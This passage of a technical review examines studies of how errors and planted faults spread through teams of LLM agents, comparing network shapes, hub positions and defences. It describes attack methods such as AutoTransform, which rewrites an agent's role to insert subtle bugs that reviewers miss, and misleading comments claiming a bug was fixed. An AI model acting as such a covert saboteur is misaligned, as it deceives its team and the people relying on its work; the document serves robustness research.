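The attack runs are a second test of the growth condition, which fails in both directions. The two chains have a spectral radius of 0, so the condition predicts that the error will die out, yet the error reached the final result in 94% and 96% of runs. CrewAI's star of four agents has a radius of 1.73, which makes βρ about 19 times δ, but only 42% of its results were infected. The spread equation also fits these runs less closely, typically missing by about 17 percentage points. CrewAI and LangGraph have the same network shape, so the difference between CrewAI's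 42% and LangGraph's 99.7% must come from something else, such as how the manager agent passes on what it reads.

The fitted recovery rate, δ, also behaves oddly. The researchers designed a filter, partly to increase recovery, that traces each claim to its origin and sends false ones back for correction. With the filter, coverage in two of the frameworks ended at 4% to 18% instead of 76% to 80%, but δ fell to zero, and in the fitted model the whole improvement came from weaker transmission. Because βρ was still greater than δ, the condition still predicted growth, even where coverage ended at 4%. The paper describes its risk measure as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

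Xie and colleagues then compared errors that started at the hub of a star with errors that started at an outer agent, again without the attacker's disguises:

| Framework | Error starts at the hub | Error starts at an outer agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

The growth condition cannot explain this gap, because the spectral radius is the same wherever the error starts. The researchers point to the network's principal eigenvector, whose entries measure how much an error at each position contributes to the fastest-growing pattern of spread. In a star network of four agents, though, the hub's entry is only 1.73 times that of an outer agent.

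The low figures for outer agents, 9.7% and 15.9%, are also hard to reconcile with near-zero recovery. If they are shares of the team, as the paper's other infection rates are, one infected worker in four would give 25%. The lower figures would then imply that the worker that received the error often did not adopt it or did not keep it. With δ fitted at zero for LangGraph's attack runs, coverage could never fall below its starting value.

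A hub in these frameworks is also a manager or supervisor that gives workers instructions and receives their reports. The experiment therefore changes the agent's authority along with its position, while the model assigns the same β to every link. A star whose hub only forwards messages might show a smaller gap. The practical advice for developers is much the same whether the gap comes from authority or position, since the hub is the agent most worth checking.

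### Reinforcement from several peers

The assumption that messages are independent attempts leads to a testable prediction that each additional neighbour holding the claim adds less to the chance of convincing a reader. With β = 0.37, the value fitted to the complete network, one such neighbour convinces a reader 37% of the time, two 60%, three 75% and four 84%.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured this curve directly and found that it was S-shaped instead. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast, and computed the probability that it would accept it too. The first acceptances had little effect, then the probability rose steeply. A plausible forecast reached a 50% chance of being accepted after three experts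 had accepted it, or about nine unreliable sources. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

If agents behave like this, a lone error may die out even in a complete network, while an error that several agents make at once can take over. Correlated mistakes would then be dangerous for a second reason, because they supply the first few endorsements. The evidence for a threshold is mixed. Agents told to be trusting adopted a forecast after a single endorsement, and highly sceptical ones ignored all ten peers. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, adding a threshold to the equation did not improve the fit. Banerjee and Moghaddas also used small models and told them how many peers agreed but not why, so a larger model that reads its colleagues' reasoning may well respond differently.

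Their simulations suggest that a shared error is hard to remove. They connected 30 agents and made a growing share of them permanent believers until the whole group had adopted the claim. When they withdrew that pressure, the whole group still held the claim. Xie and colleagues make a similar argument about late corrections, but their evidence is weaker. They counted the rounds of faulty work before somebody intervened, which rose from 1.0 to 3.9 as they moved the intervention from the second step to the sixth. That number would rise with delay even if every correction worked immediately.

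### A model with correction and a limited message budget

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, distinguish more states than Xie and colleagues do. An agent may not have met the claim, may have received it without repeating it, may be spreading it, or may have rejected it and still remember why. An agent can thus read a false claim and reject it before passing it on, which the simpler model does not represent separately. If all agents are alike, an error grows when

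```
q × τ × ρ > 1
```

where q is the chance that an agent that receives the claim adopts it, and τ is the expected exposure that a spreading agent gives each neighbour before it corrects itself. This has the same form as βρ/δ > 1, and in both models extra links make growth more likely.

The result changes if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers. Each extra link then weakens that agent's other links, and the growth number is the same for every network in which each agent has at least one reader. A fixed exposure per link seems to describe a group chat better, because one message reaches everybody at full strength. An agent that writes separate briefings under a word limit is closer to the model with a fixed amount of communication.

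Niu and colleagues also weigh the spread of errors against the benefit of hearing more opinions. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and err independently, and each adopts the majority answer among its own and its neighbours'. An agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time this way. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, errors die out as long as every agent has fewer than 25 neighbours, so 16 to 24 neighbours satisfy both requirements. If q is 2/3, errors grow once agents have 13 or more neighbours, so no number satisfies both. Correlated errors would raise the number of neighbours needed or make 90% accuracy impossible.

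An error can pass the threshold and still fail to spread widely. In Niu and colleagues' simulations with fixed exposure per link, a growth number of 1.2 led to an outbreak in only 20% of runs. They defined an outbreak as at least 7 of the 32 agents spreading the claim. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) similarly reports a reproduction number of 1.08 for teams of six agents in which about 12% of claims were false.

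Niu and colleagues tested their model on six copies of grok-4.3, with one false claim planted per task. The average number of neighbours that adopted the claim rose from 0.67 in a ring to 1.33 when each agent had four neighbours and 1.67 in a complete network. In all three, exactly one third of the agents that received the claim adopted it. The share was constant by design, because each agent saw a reliability score for its own source and a score of 0.80 for the false report, and two of the six sources scored below 0.80. Grok-4.3 followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents, but it cannot show how often grok-4.3 would adopt another agent's error without a reliability score.

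## Experiments that plant faults in teams of different structure

Huang and colleagues measured how much a faulty agent harms a team's finished work. Counting the agents that repeat a false claim does not measure this harm, because a team can contain a misled agent and still deliver correct work. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing multi-agent systems and compared the scores with and without the fault. Hierarchical teams lost the least, 5.5 points on average, while flat teams lost 10.5 and linear teams 23.7.

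The first version of the paper, *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), used only GPT-3.5. The 2025 version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also used GPT-4o, and its figures are quite different.

### AutoTransform and AutoInject

AutoTransform makes an agent faulty by rewriting its role. A language model reads the agent's instructions, identifies the agent's task, lists errors that other agents would probably miss, and writes these into new instructions. According to the prompt, guards will read the agent's output but not its instructions, so the errors must be subtle and the agent must still appear to do its job. For the coder in the shop's team, the new instructions might be to shift the boundary of a condition occasionally and otherwise write tidy, complete programs.

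An agent with such a role misleads its team deliberately, but the experimenter cannot set how often it does so. AutoInject provides that control by altering the agent's messages on their way to the others, without changing the agent's instructions. It has two settings: Pₘ is the probability that it alters a given message, and Pₑ is the share of lines or sentences it changes in an altered message. If a coder sends ten messages of 20 lines each and both settings are 0.2, about two messages will have four wrong lines each.

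A language model writes the wrong lines. For programs, it produces either a syntax error, such as a missing colon, or a bug that makes the program return wrong results. In mathematics it changes a step of the calculation, in translation it picks words with the wrong meaning, and in text evaluation it reverses the judgement. AutoInject never alters the final result, so the team always has a chance to recover.

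Huang and colleagues sorted 80 errors that AutoInject had put into programs by type. Boundary and indexing mistakes, like the shop's `total > 50`, were the most common, with 23 cases. Another 20 were wrong calculations, and 12 were faulty logic, such as an inverted condition. The rest included infinite loops, badly formatted output and wrong starting values.

### The six systems and four tasks

The systems are open research projects, two for each structure:

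| System | Structure | Members | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | linear | five agents in a simulated software company | all four |
| Self-collaboration | linear | two to five agents: analysers, coders, testers | code only |
| Camel | flat | a "user" agent that gives instructions and an "assistant" that carries them out | all four |
| SPP | flat | one model that plays three personas | code only |
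| MAD | hierarchical | two debaters and a judge | all four |
| AgentVerse | hierarchical | four agents, which the system recruits for each task | all four |

For code, the teams worked on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests. For mathematics, they answered 50 questions from CIAR, which are designed so that the intuitive answer is wrong. For translation, they translated into English 100 Chinese sentences that contain ambiguous words. For text evaluation, they compared 80 pairs of responses, one from ChatGPT and one from another model, Vicuna-13B. They chose the better response or called a tie, and earned a point each time they matched the human verdict.

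All members of a team ran on the same model, set to choose words with little randomness. The honest agents were not warned that another agent might be faulty. In the main experiments, the faulty agent was one that carried out tasks, such as MetaGPT's engineer, and the agents that assigned tasks stayed honest.

### Performance drops by structure

The three headline figures average over two models and two kinds of fault. These are the drops behind them, in points:

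| Model and fault | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

Starting scores hardly affect this comparison, because without faults the three structures scored between 53% and 56% on GPT-3.5 and between 67% and 68% on GPT-4o. The structures also rank in the same order in every row, but all the rows come from the same six systems, so this consistency is weak evidence about other linear, flat or hierarchical teams.

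Linear teams on GPT-4o fell from 67.2% to 30.1% when AutoTransform rewrote a member's role, lower than the 38.2% that linear teams on GPT-3.5 scored with the same kind of fault. Without this result, the average drop for linear teams would be 19.3 points instead of 23.7.

A better model may be better at sabotage. In the 2024 version, AutoInject did more damage than AutoTransform, which Huang and colleagues attributed partly to forgetting. As the conversation grew longer, the GPT-3.5 agents rewritten by AutoTransform lost track of their instructions to make errors and began to follow other agents who asked for corrections. On GPT-4o, AutoTransform did more damage than AutoInject in all three structures, as one would expect if GPT-4o is better at keeping to a harmful role. AutoInject does not depend on the agent's memory, and the flat teams' loss from it fell from 14.1 points on GPT-3.5 to 7.0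 on GPT-4o.

These results suggest that better language models could either help or hurt teams with faulty members, because reviewers should catch more errors but saboteurs should hide them better. The experiments also cover only agents that send wrong content. Zhou, Liu and colleagues point out in *ResMAS* that a team's agents often run on different devices, where an agent may fail.

In the 2024 version, hierarchical teams lose 23.6% of their fault-free score, while the other two structures lose 46.4% and 49.8%. The 2025 figures are drops in points, although they carry a percent sign in the paper. The underlying scores must have changed too, because the later GPT-3.5 scores give relative drops of only 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams. The conclusion of the ICML paper still contains figures from an earlier version, so anyone who quotes the paper should take the numbers from the abstract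 or the tables.

### Performance drops by task

Faulty agents lowered the teams' scores by 22.6 points on code, 9.9 on mathematics, 5.4 on text evaluation and 4.7 on translation. Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to how much precision each task requires. One wrong character can break a program, while a translation with one clumsy phrase is still mostly right.

The scoring probably also contributes. BLEURT, a model that estimates how close a text is to a reference translation, scores the translations. A sentence that gets the ambiguous word wrong can still resemble the reference and score fairly well. In text evaluation, GPT-3.5 teams matched the human verdict only about 45% of the time even without a fault. Guessing among three outcomes gives 33%, so a fault could lower their accuracy only a little before it reached chance.

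One appendix table of scores by task implies much smaller drops, including 14.3 points for code and 0.5 for text evaluation. It seems to leave MetaGPT out of the three tasks other than code. With 50 mathematics questions per system, an average over four systems must end in .0 or .5, but the table has values such as 22.67 and 50.67, which fit an average over three. The fault-free GPT-3.5 averages also match the table once MetaGPT is removed. MetaGPT lost more than the other systems on these three tasks, so leaving it out makes the average drops look smaller.

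### How often and what kind of error

To separate frequent errors from dense ones, Huang and colleagues varied the two AutoInject settings on the code task. The average scores for the six systems on GPT-3.5, which reached 64.7% without faults, were:

| Altered messages | 20% of lines wrong | 40% of lines wrong | 60% of lines wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 52.9 | | |
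| 60% | 47.5 | | |
| all | 39.1 | 29.9 | 22.7 |

(The paper prints 48.4 for the case in which all messages have 20% of their lines wrong, but the six scores it lists average 39.1. This is also the average in the main AutoInject results for code.)

The researchers conclude that more wrong messages do more harm than more errors in each message, but the evidence is fairly thin. Putting errors in 20% of the lines in 40% of messages corrupts the same amount of text as putting errors in 40% of the lines in 20% of messages, and the scores are nearly equal, at 52.9 and 53.1. A difference appears only at the next step, where the score is 47.5 with more wrong messages and 53.8 with more errors per message, a gap of about ten programming problems out of 164.

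A message with many errors may do less harm than expected because it looks suspicious. When AutoInject altered only occasional messages, three of the six systems did better with 60% of the lines in those messages wrong than with 40%, and Huang and colleagues observed that other agents were quicker to ask for a correction. Asking doesn't help when AutoInject alters every message, because the corrected version also gets new errors. In the bottom row, the score keeps falling as the share of wrong lines grows.

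Bugs were more harmful than syntax errors. With 20% of lines wrong in every message, the average score was 39.1% for bugs and 47.8% for syntax errors. A missing colon is unlike almost all the code a model has learned from, but a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0 looks perfectly normal, and an agent has to understand the task to see that it is wrong. The individual systems differ much more than these averages suggest:

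| System | No fault | With bugs | Share kept | With syntax errors | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (linear) | 50.0 | 26.8 | 54% | 29.3 | 59% |
| Self-collaboration (linear) | 76.2 | 40.9 | 54% | 75.6 | 99% |
| Camel (flat) | 62.2 | 29.3 | 47% | 42.7 | 69% |
| SPP (flat) | 65.2 | 34.8 | 53% | 28.7 | 44% |
| MAD (hierarchical) | 62.2 | 53.7 | 86% | 67.1 | 108% |
| AgentVerse (hierarchical) | 72.6 | 49.4 | 68% | 43.3 | 60% |

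Syntax errors barely reduced Self-collaboration's performance because it runs the code through an external tool, which always rejects a program with a missing colon. The tool did not catch bugs such as a wrong boundary, because a program with that mistake still runs without raising an error.

Reassuring comments made bugs harder to catch. In one case, a function meant to report whether a bank balance ever fell below zero returned "false" where it should have returned "true". The reviewing agent found the error when the code had no comments, but approved the code when the wrong line carried a comment that the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems. AutoTransform exploits this weakness, because a saboteur can write the comment along with the bug.

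### A faulty agent that gives the orders

In a separate test on the code task, Huang and colleagues compared faulty workers with faulty agents that direct the work. They used AutoTransform on the user and assistant in Camel, and on the product manager and engineer in MetaGPT. In both systems, performance dropped more when the directing agent was faulty.

Camel's prompts help explain this. They require the user agent to give all the instructions. The assistant may decline an instruction on physical, moral or legal grounds, or because it lacks the ability, but the listed reasons don't include that the instruction would lead to a wrong program. MetaGPT's engineer is in a similar position to the shop's coder who adopts the planner's error. The result also agrees with the tests by Xie and colleagues, in which errors that began with the manager of a star-shaped team spread to far more of the team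 than errors that began with a worker.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The scores given for the faulty workers, 29.3% for Camel's assistant and 26.8% for MetaGPT's engineer, match the AutoInject scores in the table above, although the text describes a comparison within AutoTransform. If the researchers did mix the two methods, the true gap may well be larger than reported, because AutoTransform usually did less damage than AutoInject to GPT-3.5 teams on code. There are no separate AutoTransform scores for these two workers to confirm this.

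This finding limits what a developer can conclude from the 5.5-point figure, which comes from hierarchical teams whose faulty member was a worker. MAD's judge was presumably never faulty, and a faulty judge could overrule both debaters.

### When planted errors improved the result

Some teams did better with errors than without them. MAD solved 67.1% of the programming problems with syntax errors in its messages and 62.2% without them, a gain of eight problems. MetaGPT gained four problems when AutoInject altered a fifth of its messages lightly. In the 2024 version, Camel's text evaluation score rose from 43.8% to 49.5%, between four and five cases out of 80. (That version gives exactly the same two numbers for AgentVerse's translations, which looks like a copying mistake, since translation scores averaged about 69.)

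Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is double checking, in which an obvious error draws attention to a less obvious one nearby. In their example, two Camel agents wrote a program to calculate Fibonacci numbers. The program already returned 0 where 1 was correct, and AutoInject planted another error just below. The second agent noticed only the planted error and asked for a correction. When the first agent rewrote that part, it fixed both errors.

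The second explanation is divergent thinking. MAD's debaters run on the same model and can repeat the same arguments. A strange statement during the debate may lead them to an answer they had not considered. This would explain why the gains came from AutoInject and not from AutoTransform, whose agents try to make their errors hard to notice.

The Fibonacci case shows that double checking can happen, but not how often it explains a gain. Several of the gains are small enough to be due to chance, even with little randomness in the models, because any change to a message alters the rest of the conversation. A useful comparison would be a team that is asked to recheck its work but has no planted error. If that team improved just as much, the extra review would explain the gain, and developers could get the same benefit without planting errors.

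More discussion did not generally help. In Camel, when errors were planted, the average length of conversations that led to correct programs fell from 9.31 rounds to 8.89, while the average for those that led to wrong programs rose from 9.79 to 11.57. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the agents spent longer on hard problems without solving them. Longer conversations may still help on some problems, since the averages mix easy problems that the agents finish quickly with hard ones on which they keep trying.

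### Whether hierarchy causes the resilience

The averages do not all weight the tasks equally. Self-collaboration and SPP ran only the code task, so the linear and flat averages each cover five combinations of system and task, while the hierarchical average covers eight. Code therefore makes up 40% of the linear and flat averages but 25% of the hierarchical one. The published figures fit this reading, because the drops by structure and the drops by task have nearly the same average when weighted by the number of combinations (11.9 and 12.0 points), while simple averages would give 13.2 and 10.7.

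Since code is the most fragile task, this favors the hierarchical teams. For GPT-3.5 with AutoInject, the scores by system make it possible to separate code from the other tasks and to calculate an average that gives all four tasks the same weight:

| Performance drop in points | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| Code only | 29.3 | 31.7 | 15.9 |
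| Other three tasks | 9.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| All four tasks weighted equally | 14.4 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Hierarchical teams still do best with equal weights, but their lead over flat teams shrinks from 9.2 points to 4.8. On code, flat teams lost slightly more than linear ones. Linear teams come last overall because of the other three tasks, where MetaGPT represents linear teams and Camel represents flat ones. MetaGPT simulates a software company, and Huang and colleagues had to adapt its prompts for translation and text evaluation. Its losses on those two tasks may be due as much to a poor fit with the task as to its one-way handovers.

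The two hierarchical systems also differ widely from each other. With bugs in every message, AgentVerse lost 23.2 points on code, as many as MetaGPT, but it started from a higher score and so kept a larger share of it (68% against 54%). With syntax errors, AgentVerse kept a smaller share than Self-collaboration or Camel, and the two linear systems lost fewer points on average (10.7) than the two hierarchical ones (12.2). Self-collaboration's external tool accounts for that result, so one feature of one system can easily change how a structure ranks.

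The evidence that hierarchical systems tolerate faults better is stronger when the faults are severe. With bugs in 60% of the lines of every message, the two hierarchical systems, MAD and AgentVerse, kept 76% and 52% of their fault-free scores, while the other four systems kept between 13% and 24%. A gap that large is unlikely to be noise in the scores. However, if structure made no difference, the two hierarchical systems would still have a 1 in 15 chance of ranking first and second. With only six systems, the results can't rule out that MAD and AgentVerse tolerate faults better for some other reason.

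Duplicate work is the most likely alternative explanation. Both debaters in MAD write a complete program, so when one is faulty, the judge still receives a complete program from the other. In MetaGPT, only the engineer writes the program. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a higher-level agent that receives several versions of the answer from members with the same job. That explanation combines a judge with duplicate work, and their experiment cannot separate the two. A linear team with two coders might do about as well if its tester ran both programs and kept the one that passed. A manager that gave each worker a different part of the shop's billing system would have no second version of any part.

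The way the systems are classified adds to the difficulty. Neither hierarchical system fits the formal definition, which requires a tree without loops. In MAD, the two debaters exchange messages and both report to the judge, which forms a loop. In AgentVerse, critics can reject a solution and suggest recruiting different experts, which starts the work again. Camel is classified as flat, meaning that its agents are equals, although one of its two agents gives all the instructions. It is also unclear whether linear teams have a leader. The first version of the paper attributes their weakness partly to the lack of one, but a later account of the paper's limitations lists linear systems among those that have a leader. If they do, having a leader cannot by itself explain why hierarchical teams did better.

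Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that, in runs without planted faults, centralized teams amplified errors less than independent ones, which is consistent with a benefit from central checking. Huang and colleagues ran each system much as its developers released it, and they acknowledge that this mixes the effects of structure with those of prompts and roles. Separating these effects would require comparing teams that have the same agents, instructions and tools and differ only in who receives whose messages.

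## Experiments on the density and shape of the communication network

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied only the links between agents to isolate the effect of who reads whose messages. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles spoke in a fixed order to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In the complete network, each agent read the messages of everyone who had spoken before it. The researchers then removed links at random until only a chain remained.

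### Removing links step by step

The researchers' measure compares two runs on the same question, one undisturbed and one in which a single agent has instructions to answer wrongly. The agent scores 1 if the team's final answer flips from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. The score for the whole network is an average over the N agents, in which dᵢ is the number of links that agent i has:

```
score = (1/N) × Σ flipᵢ / √dᵢ
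```

On 500 questions that the undisturbed team had answered correctly, the score was highest in the complete network and up to 19% lower in the chain. Shen and colleagues then gave one agent the right answer to each of 500 questions that the team had got wrong. A flip now meant that the team changed from wrong to right, and the complete network scored 10.5% higher than the chain. Dense networks therefore passed on both errors and corrections more readily.

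The two percentages understate the effect, because the formula divides each agent's flips by the square root of its number of links. Each agent in the complete network has five links, so a flip counts as 1/√5, or 0.45. In the chain, a flip counts as 1 at either end and 0.71 elsewhere. If both percentages are relative differences and all agents cause flips equally often, the complete network's answer flipped 2.2 times as often as the chain's after a planted error and 2.0 times as often after a planted right answer. These ratios would change if some agents caused more flips than others, but neither could fall below about 1.7.

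Neither set of 500 questions can show which network is better overall, because changing the answer can only hurt on questions the team already gets right and can only help on those it gets wrong. Shen and colleagues therefore measured ordinary accuracy on MMLU, which was highest at intermediate density. They recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, and their design method tries to predict which agents are which from each agent's role and the question. Two earlier methods that learn which links to cut, AgentPrune and AgentDropout, did no better than random networks of moderate density.

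### The attacker's position in NetSafe

Yu and colleagues had released *NetSafe* in October 2024, with experiments on GPT-4o-mini that are now mainly of historical interest. One of six agents had instructions to give a wrong answer and argue for it. The agents first answered alone and then revised their answers over nine more turns, after reading their neighbours' latest replies. The team gave no joint answer, so the score is the average accuracy of the five honest agents. These are their scores on the first and last turns, in percent:

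| Network | Links | 153 true-or-false facts | 127 commonsense questions | 113 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Binary tree | 5 | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Ring | 6 | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Star-ring | 10 | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Complete | 15 | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

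Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. The table only partly supports this, since the complete network has the most links but came second on facts and first on mathematics.

The attacker's position explains much of the pattern. The paper reports the attacker's eigenvector centrality, a measure of how well connected an agent and its neighbours are, as 0.232 in the chain and 0.544 in the star. These are the values for the end of a six-agent chain and the hub of a star-ring, where an outer agent would have 0.375. The attacker therefore had the least central position in the chain and the most central one in the star, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the network's shape with the effect of the attacker's position.

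Two other pairs of networks give a cleaner comparison. A ring is a chain with its two ends linked, and the extra link gives the attacker a second reader. Final accuracy was lower in the ring than in the chain by 6.0 points on facts and 3.9 points on commonsense questions, and almost the same in mathematics. A complete network is a star-ring with five more links, all between the honest outer agents, so the attacker has five readers in both. The complete network was more accurate than the star-ring on all three tasks, by 13.6 points on facts, 4.7 on commonsense questions and 1.1 on mathematics.

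Dense links also helped the honest agents influence the attacker. In a separate test, the attacker defended stereotypes, which the honest agents almost always recognised as biased. The attacker's accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the complete network but never exceeded 10.9% in the tree.

This advantage depends on how many agents are honest. As Yu and colleagues added attackers on the mathematics problems, the complete network's accuracy fell from 89.4% with no attackers to 44.3% with five. The chain did best at five of the six team sizes. Adding honest agents did not always help. With one attacker in the star, for example, accuracy on facts fell from 74.9% to 71.1% when the number of honest agents rose from seven to nine.

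### An extra link that helps and one that harms

A simple calculation reproduces both effects. Suppose the agents have to decide whether an order of exactly 50 euros has a delivery charge. Each honest agent is right 80% of the time on its own and errs independently of the others, while the attacker is always wrong. Every honest agent then adopts the majority answer among its own and those it reads, and keeps its own in a tie.

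The last agent in a chain reads only one honest neighbour. One neighbour cannot outvote it, so it keeps its starting answer, which is right 80% of the time. If it also reads the attacker, it is right only when both it and its neighbour started with the right answer, so its accuracy falls to 0.8², or 64%.

An outer agent in the star-ring reads the attacker at the hub and two honest neighbours. Suppose it has made a mistake and both neighbours are right. The vote is two against two, so it keeps its wrong answer. With a link to a third honest agent that is also right, the vote becomes three to two and it corrects itself. The table gives the accuracy over all possible combinations:

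| Answers the agent reads | Accuracy after reading |
|---|---|
| 1 honest | 80.0% |
| 1 honest, 1 attacker | 64.0% |
| 2 honest, 1 attacker | 76.8% |
| 3 honest, 1 attacker | 81.9% |
| 4 honest, 1 attacker | 86.0% |

In this example, the effect of a new link depends on which agent is at the other end. A count of links doesn't show this, which may be why density alone predicted so little in *NetSafe*.

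The calculation overstates the benefit of dense networks for two reasons. Honest agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a fourth neighbour helps less than the table indicates. The calculation also covers only one round of reading, and by the second round some honest neighbours may be repeating the attacker's answer.

### Ring, complete and scale-free networks

Jamshidi compared three networks on newer models. Each team had six agents, two each on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, which answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds while an adversary planted false claims. Besides a ring and a complete network, he tested a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have most of the links. With only six agents, that can mean little more than one or two well-connected members. Without any defence, the results were:

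| | Ring | Complete | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 80.8% | 79.5% |
| Share of claims that were false | 9.1% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| False claims, last round divided by first | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.45 |
| Cascade size | 2.1 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

The ring did best on every measure. Cascade size, which measures how far a false claim spread, was more than twice as large in the complete network as in the ring, but accuracy was only 3.4 points lower. Dense networks will therefore look much worse in a study that counts adopted errors than in one that scores answers.

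The scale-free network performed worst, even though the complete network has more links. This suggests that hubs are a greater risk than density, which agrees with tests by Xie and colleagues in which errors spread furthest when they began at a hub.

The ring's lead over the complete network is harder to explain. If agents followed the majority rule above, the complete network would reach 86.0% and the ring would average 79.4%. The results in *NetSafe* are closer to this prediction, since the complete network beat the ring on facts and mathematics but lost on commonsense questions. Jamshidi's agents may have given a confidently stated falsehood more weight than a single vote.

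Some of his figures are inconsistent, however. For the same attack by two coordinated agents, one table gives an undefended accuracy of 90.3% and another 81.7%. One table also lists Qwen2.5-7B where the others have Qwen3.8-Max. The ranking of the three networks may still be right, but the exact gaps between them are unreliable.

### Choosing the network in advance

*ResMAS* (Zhou et al., AAAI 2026) searches for the network that best withstands failures for a given number of agents and links. Agents fail by giving a random answer, which each does with probability p in each of three rounds. Otherwise, an agent answers alone in the first round and revises its answer in the next two after reading its neighbours' answers. A majority vote of all the agents decides the result.

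The researchers measure accuracy F(p) at six failure rates, from no failures to nothing but failures, and combine the values into one figure:

```
M = average of F(0) and F(1)
S = sum of F(p) at the four rates in between
R = (M + S) / (5 × F(0))
```

This is roughly the team's resilience averaged over all failure rates. A team that scores 80%, 78%, 72%, 60%, 40% and 10% at the six rates has M = 45 and S = 250, so R = 295 / 400, or 0.74. Because R is a relative measure, a weak team can have a high R. One of the researchers' example networks reached 0.812 on chess questions although it answered only 40.6% of them correctly.

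In a first test on 30 random networks, resilience rose with the number of agents and the number of links. The type of fault probably explains much of this. If six of ten agents give random answers to a question with ten options, their votes are spread across the options, and the other four can still win if they agree. An attacker, by contrast, consistently supports the same wrong answer, and the agents it persuades vote for that answer too. In Jamshidi's experiments with planted claims, accuracy fell from 83.6% with three agents to 76.8% with twelve.

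Testing a single ten-agent team on mathematics can take a few hours, so Zhou and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from a communication network and a question whether the team would answer correctly at each failure rate. Its predictions were right in 86% of test cases. They then trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to propose networks, first on 2,544 examples with random networks to teach it the output format, and then by reinforcement learning. The reward was the predicted resilience plus the share of permitted links that the proposed network used, which builds in the assumption that more links are better.

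A second stage rewrites the agents' instructions. The team works through 32 practice questions while the researchers record when an agent corrects itself after reading its neighbours' answers and when it gives up a right answer. GPT-4o-mini then writes new instructions for each agent, using these cases and the neighbours' instructions. In one example, the agent's new instructions are to pick out valid points in others' answers and watch for misleading ones.

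Zhou and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-32B agents on hard mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro and chess moves. Here are some of its resilience scores:

| | 10 agents, 10 links | 10 agents, 30 links | 20 agents, 20 links | 20 agents, 60 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.813 | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.766 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| Chess | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.790 | 0.823 |

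*ResMAS* had the highest resilience in all 27 combinations of task, team size and number of links. It beat the best of four rival methods by an average of 0.027, with leads ranging from 0.002 to 0.091. Once the method had chosen the network and the instructions, density had little effect on resilience. Tripling the number of links raised resilience by an average of 0.006, while doubling the team from 10 to 20 agents raised it by 0.032.

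Much of the benefit seems to come from the instructions. On mathematics, a rival method that designs only the network scored between 0.48 and 0.57, while two methods that improve the instructions and use a random network scored between 0.72 and 0.85. On chess, the gap between these methods was small. Zhou and colleagues report that resilience fell on every task when they left out either stage of their own method.

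For ten agents and ten links, *ResMAS* gave each agent two links, which form a ring if all ten agents are connected. The method that designs only the network attached several agents to one hub and left others isolated.

Training the network generator took 12 hours on eight A100 processors, but a developer needs to do this only once. Rewriting the instructions took up to 22 minutes and cost up to $0.90 for each task and team size. The reported figures leave out the runs that produced the predictor's training data, which may well have been expensive given how long each test takes. The generated networks also outperformed rival designs on programming problems and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini agents, after the researchers rewrote the instructions for each. These tests don't show how the networks would perform with a member that gives the same wrong answer every time.

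The majority vote also limits the effect of a single faulty agent, which has only one vote in ten or twenty. Under Shen and colleagues' definition of a team, the decision can be made by a vote, by one chosen agent or by the last speaker. If the last speaker in a chain decides, its error becomes the team's result, however few links that agent has.

### When each agent has only part of the task

In all of these experiments, every agent answers the whole question, so each honest neighbour offers another version of the answer. Many working teams divide the task instead. If five coders each write one part of a shop's billing system, a link between two of them gives neither coder a second version of their own part. A link that gives the team's tester the shop's original request would be more useful.

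*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that a view of the whole task helps. It tests how often teams carry out harmful requests from a user, not how they handle a faulty member. On the OS-Harm benchmark, a single agent completed 4.5% of the harmful tasks, while teams completed 9.1% in a star network, 13.6% in a mesh and 15.9% in a chain. These percentages match 2, 4, 6 and 7 tasks out of 44, so the order of the three networks could easily be chance.

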